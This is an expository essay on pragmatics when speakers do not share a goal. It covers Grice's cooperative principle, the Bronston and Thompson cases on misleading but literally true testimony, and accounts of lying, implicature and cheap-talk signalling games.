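# Strategic Conversation: Pragmatics When Speakers Do Not Share a Goal

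## Grice's theory of conversation and speakers who do not share a goal

Pragmatics, a field between linguistics and philosophy, studies how people mean more than their words say and how listeners work out what they mean. Most of its theories start from conversations in which the speakers share a goal, as when one person asks for directions and the other tries to help. But speakers often do not share a goal, as when witnesses face hostile lawyers, politicians debate, buyers haggle, or people dodge awkward questions at home. These speakers still imply things, and their listeners still pick up the implications, often while suspecting that they are false.

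The standard example comes from a bankruptcy hearing. Samuel Bronston owned a company that made films in Europe between 1958 and 1964 and had 37 bank accounts in five countries in 1962. After the company sought an arrangement with its creditors, a lawyer for one of them questioned Bronston under oath in June 1966 about where its money was. The lawyer asked, "Do you have any bank accounts in Swiss banks, Mr. Bronston?" Bronston said, "No, sir." The lawyer then asked, "Have you ever?" Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." The lawyer next asked whether anyone else held Swiss accounts on Bronston's behalf.

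All of this was true. Bronston had no Swiss account on the day of the hearing, and the company had had one in Zurich. But from October 1959 to June 1964 he had a personal account at a bank in Geneva, with deposits and cheques totalling more than $180,000. The government prosecuted him for perjury, arguing that his last reply implied he had never had a Swiss account of his own. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict on an answer that was not literally false if it amounted in context to a false statement. The jury convicted, and a divided appeals court upheld the verdict.

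In *Bronston v. United States* (1973) the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. The perjury statute applies to a witness who "states" something that he does not believe, and Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the Court, held that implying is not stating. He granted that the reply carried the implication, and that a listener in casual conversation might reasonably draw it. But he saw no reason why Congress would want a perjury prosecution to fix a problem that one more question could have fixed. He reasoned that a lawyer in such a hearing is there to probe, and should notice when an answer does not fit the question and ask again. Burger also worried that if juries could convict people for intending to mislead, witnesses would be held responsible for their examiners' sloppy questions, and some might be afraid to testify at all.

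A footnote in Burger's opinion suggests why the implication arises. Competent witnesses do not usually give irrelevant answers, so the questioner looks for a link between the personal question and the reply about the company, and the only link available is an unspoken "I never did".

### What is said and what is implicated

The philosopher Paul Grice had described almost the same reasoning in lectures at Harvard in 1967. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) begins with two people talking about a friend who has taken a job in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other answers that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. Grice uses *said* in a narrow sense, close to the conventional meaning of the words, so the speaker said that the friend has not been to prison. The speaker also suggested something else, perhaps that the friend is the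 type to steal, and Grice coined the word "implicature" for this kind of suggestion.

To explain how listeners get from the literal content to the implicature, Grice proposed that people in conversation normally follow a Cooperative Principle, contributing at each stage what the accepted purpose of the talk requires. He divided the principle's more specific expectations, the maxims, into four groups.

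- Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires. Asked where a friend lives, someone answers "Somewhere in the South of France". The answer is too vague to be useful, and the listener concludes that the speaker does not know the town.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack evidence for. A man whose friend has just betrayed him to a business rival remarks, "X is a fine friend". Everyone can see that he doesn't believe it, so he must mean the opposite.
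- Relation: be relevant. A stranded driver says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him that there is a garage round the corner. The remark would be pointless if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so it implicates that the garage may well be open.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly. A reviewer writes that a singer produced a series of sounds corresponding closely to the score of "Home Sweet Home". Since "sang" was available and shorter, the reader infers that the performance was dreadful.

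In each case the listener's reasoning has the same form. The speaker has said *p*. There is no reason to think the speaker has stopped cooperating, and saying *p* would not be cooperative unless the speaker also thought *q*. The speaker knows that the listener can see this and has done nothing to prevent the conclusion. So the speaker means *q*. Because the inference depends on presuming that the speaker is cooperating, a speaker can cancel it without contradiction. The passer-by could add that he doesn't know whether the garage is open, and Bronston could have added "and so did I".

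Grice distinguished several ways of failing to fulfil a maxim. A speaker may opt out openly ("my lips are sealed"). Two maxims may clash, as when a speaker would like to name the French town where someone lives but has no evidence for any particular town. A speaker may also *flout* a maxim, which means breaking it so blatantly that the listener is bound to notice and look for a reason. Grice's example is a teacher's reference for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's English and regular attendance. The teacher obviously could have said more, so the reader gathers that the candidate is no good at philosophy. Finally, a speaker may violate a maxim quietly, in which case Grice says he is liable to mislead.

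Bronston's reply was a violation of this quiet kind, except that part of it was visible. Listeners could see that his answer did not match the question, and this mismatch prompted the inference, but they could not see the fact he left out, the Geneva account. A listener who assumed he was cooperating would follow Grice's reasoning correctly and reach a false belief.

Whether a listener in that room was entitled to presume cooperation is another matter. Grice did not require the parties to be friends. Two people mending a car together share an immediate aim, even if each plans to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. For a time he thought of cooperation as a sort of contract, but he gave that up, partly because it fitted quarrels badly. He hoped instead to show that anyone who cares about giving and receiving information, or about influencing others, has reason to follow the maxims,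 and he admitted that he was not sure it could be done. Asher and Lascarides (2013), in *Strategic conversation*, argue that his derivation breaks down when the listener does not believe that the speaker is cooperating. (They call Bronston's questioner a prosecutor, a common slip. The prosecution came later, because of what he said to the creditor's lawyer.)

### Common ground

Grice's reasoning also needs both parties to have the same facts available, and to know that they do. Such information is called the *common ground* of a conversation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred to say that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends the same message separately to Barney. Both men now know about her visit, but neither knows that the other does. If she had sent them a joint email, her visit would have been common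 ground between them. In *Common Ground* (2002), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker uses common belief as the basic model, which means that everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end.

An assertion normally adds its content to the common ground, but only because the hearer takes the speaker to be truthful. If Wilma tells Betty that Fred snores and Betty suspects a lie, it does not become common ground that Fred snores. Opponents routinely suspect each other of lying. But as Stalnaker observes, even a listener whom no argument will persuade comes to believe that the other person has spoken. After Bronston replied, he and the lawyer both knew, and knew that the other knew, that he had answered a question about himself with a fact about his company.

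It is less clear whether the implied denial also became common ground. Stalnaker allows common ground to differ from common belief, for instance when people go along with an assumption or a pretence. On a rival view, common ground consists of normative states, such as the commitments speakers take on, rather than beliefs. That view suits adversaries better, because a claim can then be common ground between two people even if neither believes it.

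### Lying and misleading

The dictionary definition of lying is making a false statement with the intention to deceive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, this definition has numerous problems, and no definition is universally accepted. Traditionally, a liar *says* something he believes to be false, while a misleading speaker says something true and conveys something false by implicature. Asher and Lascarides call the latter misdirection.

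American courts also distinguish false statements from misleading ones. Patrick Thompson had taken three loans totaling $219,000 from one bank. When the bank failed and the government tried to collect, he disputed the bill and said he had borrowed $110,000, the size of his first loan. A jury convicted him under a statute against false statements, and the lower courts held that a misleading statement was enough. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because a misleading statement can be true. For example, a surgeon who tells a patient "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" is telling the truth, but misleadingly, if 99 of those patients died.

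They did not, however, clear Thompson. They sent the case back for a decision on whether his words were false *in context*. Thompson conceded that the same words would have been false if he had been asked whether he borrowed $269,000, the sum on his bill with interest. Justice Samuel Alito, concurring, imagined a child who has eaten all twelve cookies on a plate. Her mother asks whether she ate them all, and she says "I ate three". The statement is literally true, because she ate three and then nine more, but it is false as an answer to her mother's question. Alito concluded that no clear line divides statements that are false in context from statements that merely mislead.

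Burger had faced the same problem in 1973. The trial judge in Bronston's case had given the example of a man who enters a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how often, says five. Burger doubted that this answer was even technically true, because the truth of an answer depends on the question it is meant to answer. Bronston's reply escaped this test because it did not answer the question. It is a little odd that a witness who answers the question with too low a number has spoken falsely, while one who avoids the question has told the truth.

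Some philosophers have therefore redrawn the line between lying and misleading. Viebahn (2021), in *The Lying-Misleading Distinction*, bases it on what the speaker commits to, so that what is literally said no longer settles the matter. On this account, speakers who commit to something take on a responsibility to justify their claim to know it, and the test is whether they could consistently dismiss a challenge to do so. Pepp (2022), in *What Is the Commitment in Lying*, accepts the motivation for this account but objects that Viebahn does not adequately explain the commitment. Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer, in *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment*, gave 400 people fourteen short stories in which a speaker deceives by implicature, and found evidence that the traditional definition is too narrow for what people call lying.

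### What "non-cooperative" can mean

Writers apply "non-cooperative" to having opposed interests, breaking a maxim, lying, and misleading with true words. These need to be distinguished because any one can occur without some of the others.

| Case | Opposed interests? | Breaks a maxim? | Lies? | Misleads with true words? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronston's first "No, sir" | yes | no | no | no |
| Bronston's reply about Zurich | yes | yes, quietly | no | yes |
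| A false "No, never" in its place | yes | yes, quietly | yes | no |
| A refusal to answer | yes | opts out | no | no |
| The reference for the philosophy job | no | yes, openly | no | no |
| A false story that protects a surprise party | no | yes, quietly | yes | no |

Bronston and the lawyer were already on opposite sides when he gave his first answer, yet it was true, direct and sufficient. In the party story, someone tells a plain lie to a person who wants the same thing. So if we call an exchange non-cooperative because the speakers' goals conflict, we still do not know whether anyone in it will break a maxim, let alone deceive.

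The word "strategic" is similarly ambiguous. Asher and Lascarides call a conversation strategic when the participants' interests do not align, which makes the term equivalent to "non-cooperative." Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026), in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, reserve "non-cooperative" for the conflict of goals and use "strategic" for how effectively a move serves the speaker who makes it. By their usage, a friendly chat can contain strategic moves, and a hostile witness can make unstrategic ones. In their example, a witness is asked, "Are you taking any medication?" A plain "yes" and a plain "no" look equally cooperative, but one may help the witness's side and the other hurt it. They also point out that speakers with opposed goals have good reason to follow the maxims, or to seem to, since a witness who looks cooperative is easier to believe.

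### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Much of the work on opposed speakers uses tools from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a game, each *player* chooses from a set of options and receives a *payoff*, a number for how good the outcome is for that player. For example, one child hides a coin in her left or right hand and another guesses which. If he guesses correctly he gets the coin, and if not she keeps it. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the two payoffs always add up to zero. This makes it a *zero-sum game*, in which whatever one player gains the other loses.

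An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. "Always hide it in the right hand" cannot be part of an equilibrium in this game, because the guesser would learn to say "right" and the hider would then do better by switching. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with even chances, so that neither can gain by changing alone. Economists call a game "non-cooperative" when the players cannot make binding agreements, even if they want exactly the same outcome.

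Zheng and colleagues treat criminal trials as zero-sum because one side wins and the other loses, though they acknowledge that American prosecutors have a duty to seek justice and not only convictions. Few conversations are purely zero-sum. A buyer and a seller disagree about the price, but both may prefer some sale to none. Even Bronston and the creditor's lawyer were not opposed on every point. If the government's theory was right, the lawyer wanted to find money that Bronston wanted to keep hidden, but Bronston still needed the lawyer to understand him, because the lawyer would probably have asked again if the reply had not sounded like an answer.

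## Can cooperation explain what opponents imply to each other?

Bronston's reply could mislead the lawyer only if the lawyer heard it as an answer, and in Grice's reasoning that depends on presuming that the speaker is cooperating. Asher and Lascarides argue that a lawyer who suspected Bronston would have had no basis for this presumption, but would still have heard him deny having an account. To make this argument, they needed a version of Grice's principles exact enough to show where the reasoning stops without that presumption.

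### Six defaults

They restate Grice's ideas as six *defaults*, rules about what people normally do. A listener relies on a default until there is evidence against it in the case at hand.

- Rationality: people act so as to bring about what they intend.
- Sincerity: people believe what they say.
- Quantity: people say as much as their conversational goals require.
- Competence: if you think that a speaker believes something, you should believe it too.
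- Sincerity about Intentions: people who openly show that they have a goal really do have it.
- Strong Cooperativity: when one person openly shows a goal, the other person takes it on.

A speaker shows a goal "openly" when their words imply that they have it and they want the listener to recognise this. Under a further rule, people who ask a question normally show openly that they want to know the answer. Together with Strong Cooperativity, this means that someone who hears a question normally either wants the questioner to get an answer or explains why they will not take on that goal.

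The standard test for such a theory is a short exchange about an exam. One person asks, "Did all of the students pass?" and another replies, "Some passed." Most people conclude that not all of them did, although "some passed" is literally true even if everyone passed. Linguists call this conclusion a *scalar* implicature, because "none", "some" and "all" form a scale, and a speaker who picks the weaker word suggests that the stronger one would be wrong. If those three words are the available choices, the derivation is as follows.

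1. The questioner has openly shown a wish to know whether all the students passed.
2. By Sincerity, the other person believes that some passed. By Competence, the questioner should believe it too.
3. By Strong Cooperativity, the other person wants the questioner to know whether all of them passed.
4. By Rationality, the other person chose "some passed" as a way of achieving this, so the reply must provide an answer.
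5. "All passed" would also have provided an answer, and it would have satisfied both Strong Cooperativity and Quantity. So the speaker must have avoided it because it would have broken Sincerity. The speaker therefore does not believe that all of them passed.
6. If the questioner assumes that the speaker knows the results, it follows that the speaker believes that not all of them passed. By Competence, the questioner comes to believe this as well.

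Every step after step 3 depends on it. A teacher who wanted to hide the results could say "some passed" when everyone had. A listener who suspected this would not expect the reply to answer the question, and so would have no reason to wonder why the teacher did not say "all".

### The same steps with a suspicious listener

If the lawyer trusts Bronston, he can infer a "no" from the reply in much the same way. If Bronston wanted to inform the lawyer and had once had a Swiss account of his own, he would say so. He mentions only the company's account, so the lawyer concludes that Bronston never had one.

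Now suppose the lawyer believes that Bronston did have an account. Competence fails first, because the lawyer will not believe that there was no account. People generally know which accounts they have held, so the lawyer also concludes that Bronston knows about his, and Sincerity fails, at least for the implied denial. A rational man in Bronston's position would not choose this reply if he meant to give a true and informative answer, so the lawyer infers that Bronston never took on the goal of informing him. Strong Cooperativity therefore fails too, and without it the lawyer cannot take Step 3 or derive the implicature.

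The defaults therefore put Bronston's reply in the same class as "I refuse to answer" or a random remark like "I'm six feet tall". Asher and Lascarides think this is plainly wrong, since any competent speaker hears the reply as much closer to an answer. They cite the prosecution as evidence, since the government heard the reply as a denial and knew the denial was false.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the charge does not show what the creditor's lawyer suspected when he heard Bronston's reply. The prosecutors were interpreting an old exchange between other people, and they could work out what Bronston had wanted the lawyer to believe.

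An invented example avoids this problem, because the suspicious person is the one asking. Justin is jealous of Valentino, Janet's old boyfriend, and Janet wants Justin to leave her alone. He asks, "Have you been seeing Valentino this past week?" She replies, "Valentino has mononucleosis." Valentino does have mononucleosis, which people often catch by kissing. Justin doesn't expect a straight answer, but he takes Janet to be telling him that she hasn't seen Valentino. If he later finds out that she has, he will be angry with her, and Asher and Lascarides think he will be justified. On the Gricean derivation, he should never have taken her to be denying anything, so his anger makes no sense.

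They conclude that Griceans have confused what a reply conveys with whether to believe it. Justin's suspicions give him good reason to doubt Janet's denial, but he still understands that she is denying it. This conclusion rests on their own judgement of an invented conversation, a judgement that experimenters have since begun to test. But it is hard to resist, and most critics of the argument share it.

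Asher and Lascarides suspect that even direct answers raise this problem. When Bronston said "No, sir" to the first question, there were many earlier statements in the hearing that he might have been denying. If a listener connects "no" to the latest question only by assuming that the speaker wants to answer it, then a listener who knows that the speaker is lying can't work out what the lie is. This part of their case is less persuasive, because a Gricean can say that the rules of the language determine how to interpret "no" and use the maxims only for meaning that goes beyond those rules.

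### Gricean replies

One objection is that Strong Cooperativity requires too much. The philosopher Mitchell Green, whose 1995 paper Asher and Lascarides discuss, thinks people need to adopt a questioner's intentions only as far as the purpose of the conversation requires. He adds that asking a question creates a purpose, which is for the other person to answer it completely if they can. But when Justin questions Janet, that purpose is his, and without something like Strong Cooperativity it does not become hers, because she does not want to give him a complete answer.

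Green could fall back on a simpler rule, that people normally interpret a reply as an answer if it can be one. This rule covers Janet's reply, and Asher and Lascarides do not object to it. But they point out that anyone who adopts it directly is no longer using Grice's maxims to explain why the reply counts as an answer. Their own explanation starts from the links that make one remark a response to another, rather than from the maxims.

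A Gricean might instead say that Janet's reply would have been an indirect answer if the couple had been cooperating, while a remark about her height would not. This is true and separates the two remarks, but it leaves open what Janet means in their actual conversation. Justin is angry about what she told him, and a claim about what she would have meant if she had been more honest can hardly explain that.

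People can be relevant without sharing each other's goals, so the maxim of Relation assumes less than Strong Cooperativity. It rules out the remark about being six feet tall, but it does not explain why a listener would infer "no" from Bronston's sentence, because a relevant reply need not be an answer. "That's an interesting question" is relevant to the question it comments on, and Bronston's sentence could be adding a fact about Swiss accounts to his earlier "No, sir".

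Asher and Lascarides argue that a witness's oath to tell the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth does not explain why listeners can hold the witness to whatever they imply. If it did, every implicature would be part of what the witness has sworn to, and the Supreme Court should have upheld Bronston's conviction. An oath also cannot explain Janet's case, because she has not sworn one.

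Other Griceans distinguish between kinds of cooperation. In his commentary *Indirect answers and cooperation*, Christopher Potts responded to a 2008 workshop paper in which Asher and Lascarides had begun to move away from cooperative principles, which he thought was too hasty. He argued, mainly using examples of indirect answers to direct questions, that linguistic cooperation remains essential even when people's other preferences diverge. He also argued that coherence and common ground can account for much of what listeners add to the literal meaning, which brings him fairly close to the position he was criticising.

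Lumsden's *Kinds of conversational cooperation* (2008) examines this strategy more generally. Its supporters say that Grice's principle covers only linguistic cooperation, so it can apply to speakers who are at odds over everything else. Lumsden thinks the distinction is defensible only if a goal outside language can determine what counts as linguistic cooperation. This is plausible when two people are mending a car, since the repair determines which remarks are helpful. Opponents are a harder case, because the lawyer's goal and Bronston's would call for different replies. Lumsden concludes that the principle needs qualifying where interests conflict but can still play a significant part in pragmatics.

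### Appearing to cooperate

*The Grice Is Right* (Berstler 2025) gives the best Gricean answer so far, and it begins by showing that linguistic cooperation explains little. Sam, a cryptocurrency mogul, is talking to his lawyer, Rose, who needs to know about his finances to help him. She asks whether he has ever had a bank account in Hong Kong. He says that his company had one there for about six months, and she concludes that he had none himself. Later Yuna, an investigative journalist who knows that Sam is laundering money through personal accounts in Zurich, asks him about Switzerland. He gives the same sort of reply, and Yuna understands the implied "no" just as well as Rose did.

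Sam and Yuna cooperate in some ways. They speak the same language, they take turns, and Sam speaks into Yuna's voice recorder. But as Berstler points out, none of this requires him to answer her question. If Yuna knows only that Sam is helping to conduct an interview, for all she knows he has declined to answer.

Berstler proposes that a speaker who implies something need only aim to *appear* to cooperate. The proposal uses Grice's later idea that speakers intend their listeners to reach the meaning by a particular route. Suppose you ask a friend who cannot talk which film he wants to see. He wants to see a cowboy film called *Flat-top Mountain*, so he draws a cowboy hat. You mistake the hat for a mountain and guess the right film, but only by luck and without fully understanding him.

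Sam wants Yuna to assume, falsely, that the two of them are pooling what they know about his finances, and to conclude that he must be answering her question. Yuna knows that the assumption is false, but she also knows that Sam wants her to make it. She can suppose it for a moment and infer that he means he never had an account. Berstler improves on the counterfactual reply because Yuna's conclusion is about what Sam *does* mean.

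Some speakers do not even hope to deceive. Don is having an affair with Faye and barely hides it from his wife, Betty. When Betty asks whether he has seen Faye lately, he says, "She's had Covid." Don wants Betty to recognise both that this is a denial and that it is insincere, because that is how he shows his contempt for her. To cover such cases, Berstler uses Stalnaker's common ground, which can include things that people merely accept for the sake of the conversation. Don and Betty both act as if he were giving her information, though both know he is not.

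The account also suits courtrooms. A defendant who has no hope of fooling the prosecutor may still want to look honest to the jury. The prosecutor knows this, and so understands what the defendant is implying. Grice hinted at something similar in 1989, writing that exchanges like cross-examination honour the Cooperative Principle at least to the extent of "aping its application".

This is close to Asher and Lascarides's view. They describe Janet and Bronston as *rhetorically cooperative*, meaning that each makes the kind of move that a fully cooperative speaker would make. They differ from Berstler over how the listener can tell. They considered a Gricean who appeals to Bronston's evident wish to seem to be answering, and asked how anyone recognises that wish. They think the norms for connecting one remark to another make his reply an answer, and that listeners infer his intention from this.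 For Berstler, Yuna starts from what she knows about Sam, which is that he has something to hide and wants to look as if he doesn't. She can therefore expect him to act as if he is answering.

Berstler's account may rule out too much. Berstler thinks that two people who are only swearing at each other cannot make implicatures, because they do not even appear to be exchanging information. But suppose that mid-fight one of them shouts, "Did you take my keys?" and the other shouts back, "Screw you, I was at work all day!" The reply clearly implies "no". Berstler could say that the appearance of cooperation returned for one remark. But if it can return that easily, it is hard to imagine an implicature that would count against the theory.

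### Does cooperative speech come first?

If people in conflict only imitate cooperation, then cooperation may not deserve its central place in theories of meaning. Beaver and Stanley (2023) argue in *The Politics of Language* that it does not. They call talk *straight* when the speaker expects the listener to recognise what the speaker is doing with it, and *hustle* when it has further effects, whether or not the speaker planned them. They object that philosophers build their theories on straight talk and treat everything else as a departure from it. They cite Asher and Lascarides to show that people draw implicatures even in openly hostile exchanges. They accept that cooperative principles may explain many of Grice's classic examples, but deny that this makes cooperative speech foundational.

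Beaver and Stanley also object to the philosopher David Lewis's theory of how words get their meanings. Lewis proposed that a population uses a language when its members have a convention of speaking truthfully in it and trusting each other to do so. Because people also joke and tell tall tales, he restricted the convention to serious situations, in which the speaker knows something the listener wants to know and the speaker wants to share it. Beaver and Stanley endorse a reply by Jessica Keiser, who also argues in *Non-Ideal Foundations of Language* that philosophers have concentrated too much on idealised, cooperative speakers. Her example is a population of New Yorkers who are always sarcastic or joking. On Lewis's theory they have no language, but surely they do. But the example is hard to imagine in detail. It is unclear, for instance, how children could learn from such people what the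 words mean.

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) defends the older view as part of an argument that the language models of the time could not make assertions. On this account, a cooperative speaker gives proper weight to the listener's conversational goal when deciding what to say. Almotahari holds that we should study assertion through successful exchanges of this kind, as chemists might study gold through pure samples. Deception and manipulation are common but "parasitic", because they are possible only against a background of regular cooperation. Kant made a similar point about false promises. Liars, too, succeed partly by seeming to do their share in a joint effort to pass on knowledge.

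Beaver and Stanley take this thought seriously. They ask whether anyone could be a deliberate hustler in a world without straight talk, and they allow that hustle may depend on straight talk but not the reverse. But they reject the inference that the study of hustle can therefore be put off. They compare the study of meaning with political philosophy, where it is at least arguable that we need a theory of justice before we can say what social change should aim at. They see no such excuse for delay in the study of meaning, because Grice did not set out to supply the concepts for studying uncooperative talk.

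Both sides may be partly right. Implying things to opponents may depend on there being plenty of honest talk in the world, even if the listener does not presume honesty on a given occasion. Similarly, counterfeit money would be useless if there were no real money, but a shopkeeper can see that a forged note is meant to be a twenty without believing that it is one. Asher and Lascarides have a strong argument against a presumption of honesty on each occasion, but it does not show that people could imply things to each other if nobody ever cooperated. Almotahari's defence of the need for a general background of honest talk does not explain how Justin infers "no" from the remark about mononucleosis.

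### What counts as cooperation

Some of the disagreement is about what "cooperation" means. Davies (2000) argues that linguists often represent the Cooperative Principle in a way that conflicts with its place in Grice's programme. In everyday life, cooperative people make things easier for each other, but Grice's principle allows speakers to leave things out or speak non-literally and expect the listener to do the extra work of interpreting them. Johnson (2016), in *Cooperation with Multiple Audiences*, similarly complains that the psychologist Steven Pinker mischaracterised Grice's views on cooperation when he faulted Grice for overlooking speakers and hearers who are not cooperating.

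Beaver and Stanley use "cooperative" more strictly than most people would. In one of their stories, Linda wants to go to a particular restaurant for her anniversary, which her partner Sofia has forgotten. Instead of suggesting it, Linda mentions a colleague's mouth-watering stories about the food, and on another day she reads a five-star review as if by chance. Sofia books a table and is delighted with herself for thinking of it. Everything Linda says is true, and she believes the evening will be good for them both. But because she hides what she is doing, Beaver and Stanley do not count her as fully cooperative.

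Asher and Lascarides separate three levels of cooperativity. The lowest, *basic cooperativity*, means using words with their conventional meanings so that others can understand them. The middle level is *rhetorical cooperativity*. The highest, *Gricean cooperativity*, means normally taking on the goals the other person reveals and speaking sincerely. Their example of the lowest level is an exchange between a reporter and a senator's spokesman. The reporter asked whether there was a reason the senator wouldn't say if someone else had bought suits for him. The spokesman replied that the senator had reported every gift he had ever received. When the reporter objected that this wasn't the question, the spokesman repeated his answer.

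| Kind of cooperation | Janet | The spokesman | Enough for an implied answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | yes | yes | no |
| Rhetorical | yes | no | yes |
| Gricean | no | no | yes |

Janet's denial depends on rhetorical cooperation, as almost everyone in this dispute can agree, but not on Gricean cooperation. Choosing between these definitions of "cooperation" does not explain how Justin recognises an answer from someone he distrusts. Berstler checks this with two readings of Grice's principle. On one reading, the principle only tells people to pursue rationally whatever goals they share, and Sam and Yuna share no goal that requires him to answer. On the other, it is a social norm that does require an answer, but Yuna has good reason to think Sam is breaking it. She can't presume on either reading that he has answered her, yet she knows he has told her "no".

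## Signalling between people whose interests differ

In Grice's account, the listener starts by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. Game theorists instead represent the speaker's and listener's goals as payoffs, and work out what the speaker has reason to say and what the listener has reason to believe. How far the listener should trust the speaker follows from the payoffs, and can range from completely to not at all.

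### Signalling games and Lewis's conventions

In a *signalling game*, one player, the *sender*, knows something that the other, the *receiver*, does not. The economist Joel Sobel (2007) sets out the parts of such a game in *Signaling Games*.

- The sender's *type*, *t*, is the fact that only the sender knows. The receiver knows how probable each type was beforehand, π(*t*).
- The sender chooses a *signal*, *s*.
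- The receiver sees the signal but not the type, and chooses an *action*, *a*, which ends the game.
- Each player gets a *payoff*, which may depend on *t*, *s* and *a*.
- The sender's *strategy* gives the probability μ(*t*, *s*) that type *t* sends signal *s*. The receiver's strategy gives a response to each signal.

The strategies form an equilibrium if no type of sender could do better with another signal, given how the receiver responds, and the receiver could not do better with another action, given what they can infer from the signal. The receiver makes this inference with Bayes' rule. After signal *s*, the probability of type *t* is μ(*t*, *s*)π(*t*) divided by the sum of that product over all types.

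David Lewis introduced a simple model of this kind in *Convention* (1969), for players who want the same thing. He started from simple signals like the one Paul Revere used, in which one lantern in a Boston church tower meant that British troops were coming by land and two meant by sea (Planer and Godfrey-Smith 2020, *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*). A watcher in the tower could see which way the troops were leaving, and the people across the river could not. If both sides follow the code, the warning is always right and neither side could do better by changing its part alone. The reverse code would work equally well, so one lantern means "by land" only because each side expects the other to use it that way.

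Lewis wanted to explain how words could have conventional meanings without anyone having agreed on them. Bertrand Russell had pointed out that we can hardly imagine speechless elders meeting to agree to call a cow a cow. Lewis developed a theory of convention that needs no agreement, explicit or tacit (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), though some philosophers conclude instead that language does not rest on convention. There is some evidence that conventions can form without agreement. In *David Lewis in the lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2018) had small groups play Lewis's signalling game, and the groups quickly developed conventions about what the signals meant.

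### An adviser who wants a little more

Lewis's players have no reason to mislead each other. When players do have a reason, the receiver needs some ground for believing the signal. One such ground is that the signal is harder to send when it is false. In Michael Spence's model of the job market, employers can treat education as a sign of ability because less able workers find it harder to acquire. But anyone can say "I'm very able". Economists call messages *cheap talk* when the payoffs do not depend directly on which message the sender chooses. If every applicant wants the highest wage, they will all say whatever gets it, and the employer learns nothing from what they say.

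In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what cheap talk can achieve when interests differ only in part. Suppose an engineer advises a council on repairing a bridge. The right sum for the council to spend, *t*, is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million, and only the engineer knows it. She wants the council to spend a little more, *t* + *b*, where *b* is her *bias*. Each side loses the square of the distance between the sum spent, *a*, and the sum it wants. With sums measured in millions of dollars, the council's payoff is −(*a* − *t*)² and the engineer's is −(*a* − *t* − *b*)². Let *b* be 0.05, or $50,000.

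The engineer will not simply report *t*. If the council believed her figures, she would add $50,000 to each. The council would learn to subtract $50,000, and she would then add $100,000, so no exact code can last.

A coarser code can. Wolitzky (2024) gives the proof in *Lecture 4*, an MIT lecture on cheap talk. For any two sums that her messages might lead the council to spend, there is one value of *t* at which the sum she wants lies exactly halfway between them, so she doesn't mind which the council picks. For every lower *t* she prefers the smaller sum, and for every higher *t* the larger. The council can therefore learn from a message only that *t* lies in a certain interval. The two sums also cannot be very close together, because at the value of *t* where she is indifferent, the council's ideal sum and hers both lie between them, and those ideals are *b* apart. So there is room for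 only a limited number of sums, and therefore of intervals.

The engineer is indifferent at each cut-point between reporting the interval below and the interval above, and this determines the intervals' lengths. When the council knows only the interval, it spends the midpoint. If the interval below a cut-point has length *ℓ* and the one above has length *ℓ′*, the midpoints are *ℓ*/2 below and *ℓ′*/2 above the cut-point, while the engineer's ideal is *b* above it. The two midpoints are equally far from her ideal when *ℓ*/2 + *b* = *ℓ′*/2 − *b*, which gives *ℓ′* = *ℓ* + 4*b*, so each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below.

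With *N* intervals, the first of length *ℓ*, the total length is *Nℓ* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *ℓ* must be greater than zero, *N* intervals are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. For *b* = 0.05, this expression is 0.6 with three intervals and 1.2 with four, so the engineer can convey at most three. The first has length 0.4/3, or about 0.133, and the others are about 0.333 and 0.533.

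| The engineer's message | Range of *t* | What the council spends |
|---|---|---|
| "minor work" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 ($67,000) |
| "moderate work" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.3 ($300,000) |
| "major work" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 ($733,000) |

The speaker is least precise about large sums because she is tempted to overstate the amount. She knows the exact figure and could state it, but the council would have no reason to believe her.

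This hurts the engineer as well as the council. With no advice, the council would spend $500,000 and miss its ideal by about $289,000 on average (taking the square root of the average squared miss). The three messages reduce this to $126,000. The engineer's own average miss is then $136,000, whereas if she could bind herself to report the exact figure it would be only $50,000. Under these assumptions both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. (The original proof that such equilibria exist contained some errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, repaired. The theorem itself was correct.)

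The number of possible intervals falls as the bias grows. Two intervals are possible only if 4*b* is less than 1, so once the engineer wants an extra $250,000 or more, the council spends $500,000 whatever she says. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) extends the model to conversations with witnesses. In one of its cases, a witness raises the speaker's effective bias from δ to δ + δ². A bias of 0.08 is just small enough to allow three intervals in private, but with the witness it becomes 0.0864, which allows only two.

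The result also depends on the sender being able to misstate the truth slightly. Suppose the right sum can only be $0, $250,000, $500,000 or $750,000. An engineer with a bias of $50,000 then has no reason to lie, because even the smallest lie would take the council $200,000 past the sum she wants. Wolitzky's lecture uses a similar example and notes that honesty breaks down again if the possible values are close enough together. Restricting the possible answers may also help a lawyer who insists on a yes or no, since the witness can't exaggerate slightly.

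### Opponents with nothing in common

In a zero-sum game, cheap talk conveys nothing useful. Suppose that in the coin-guessing game the hider may first say, "It's in my left hand." The guesser can ignore this, so he does at least as well as he would without it. But the hider can choose her words without regard to where the coin is, and then the guesser gains nothing by listening. So in equilibrium he does exactly as well as if she had kept quiet.

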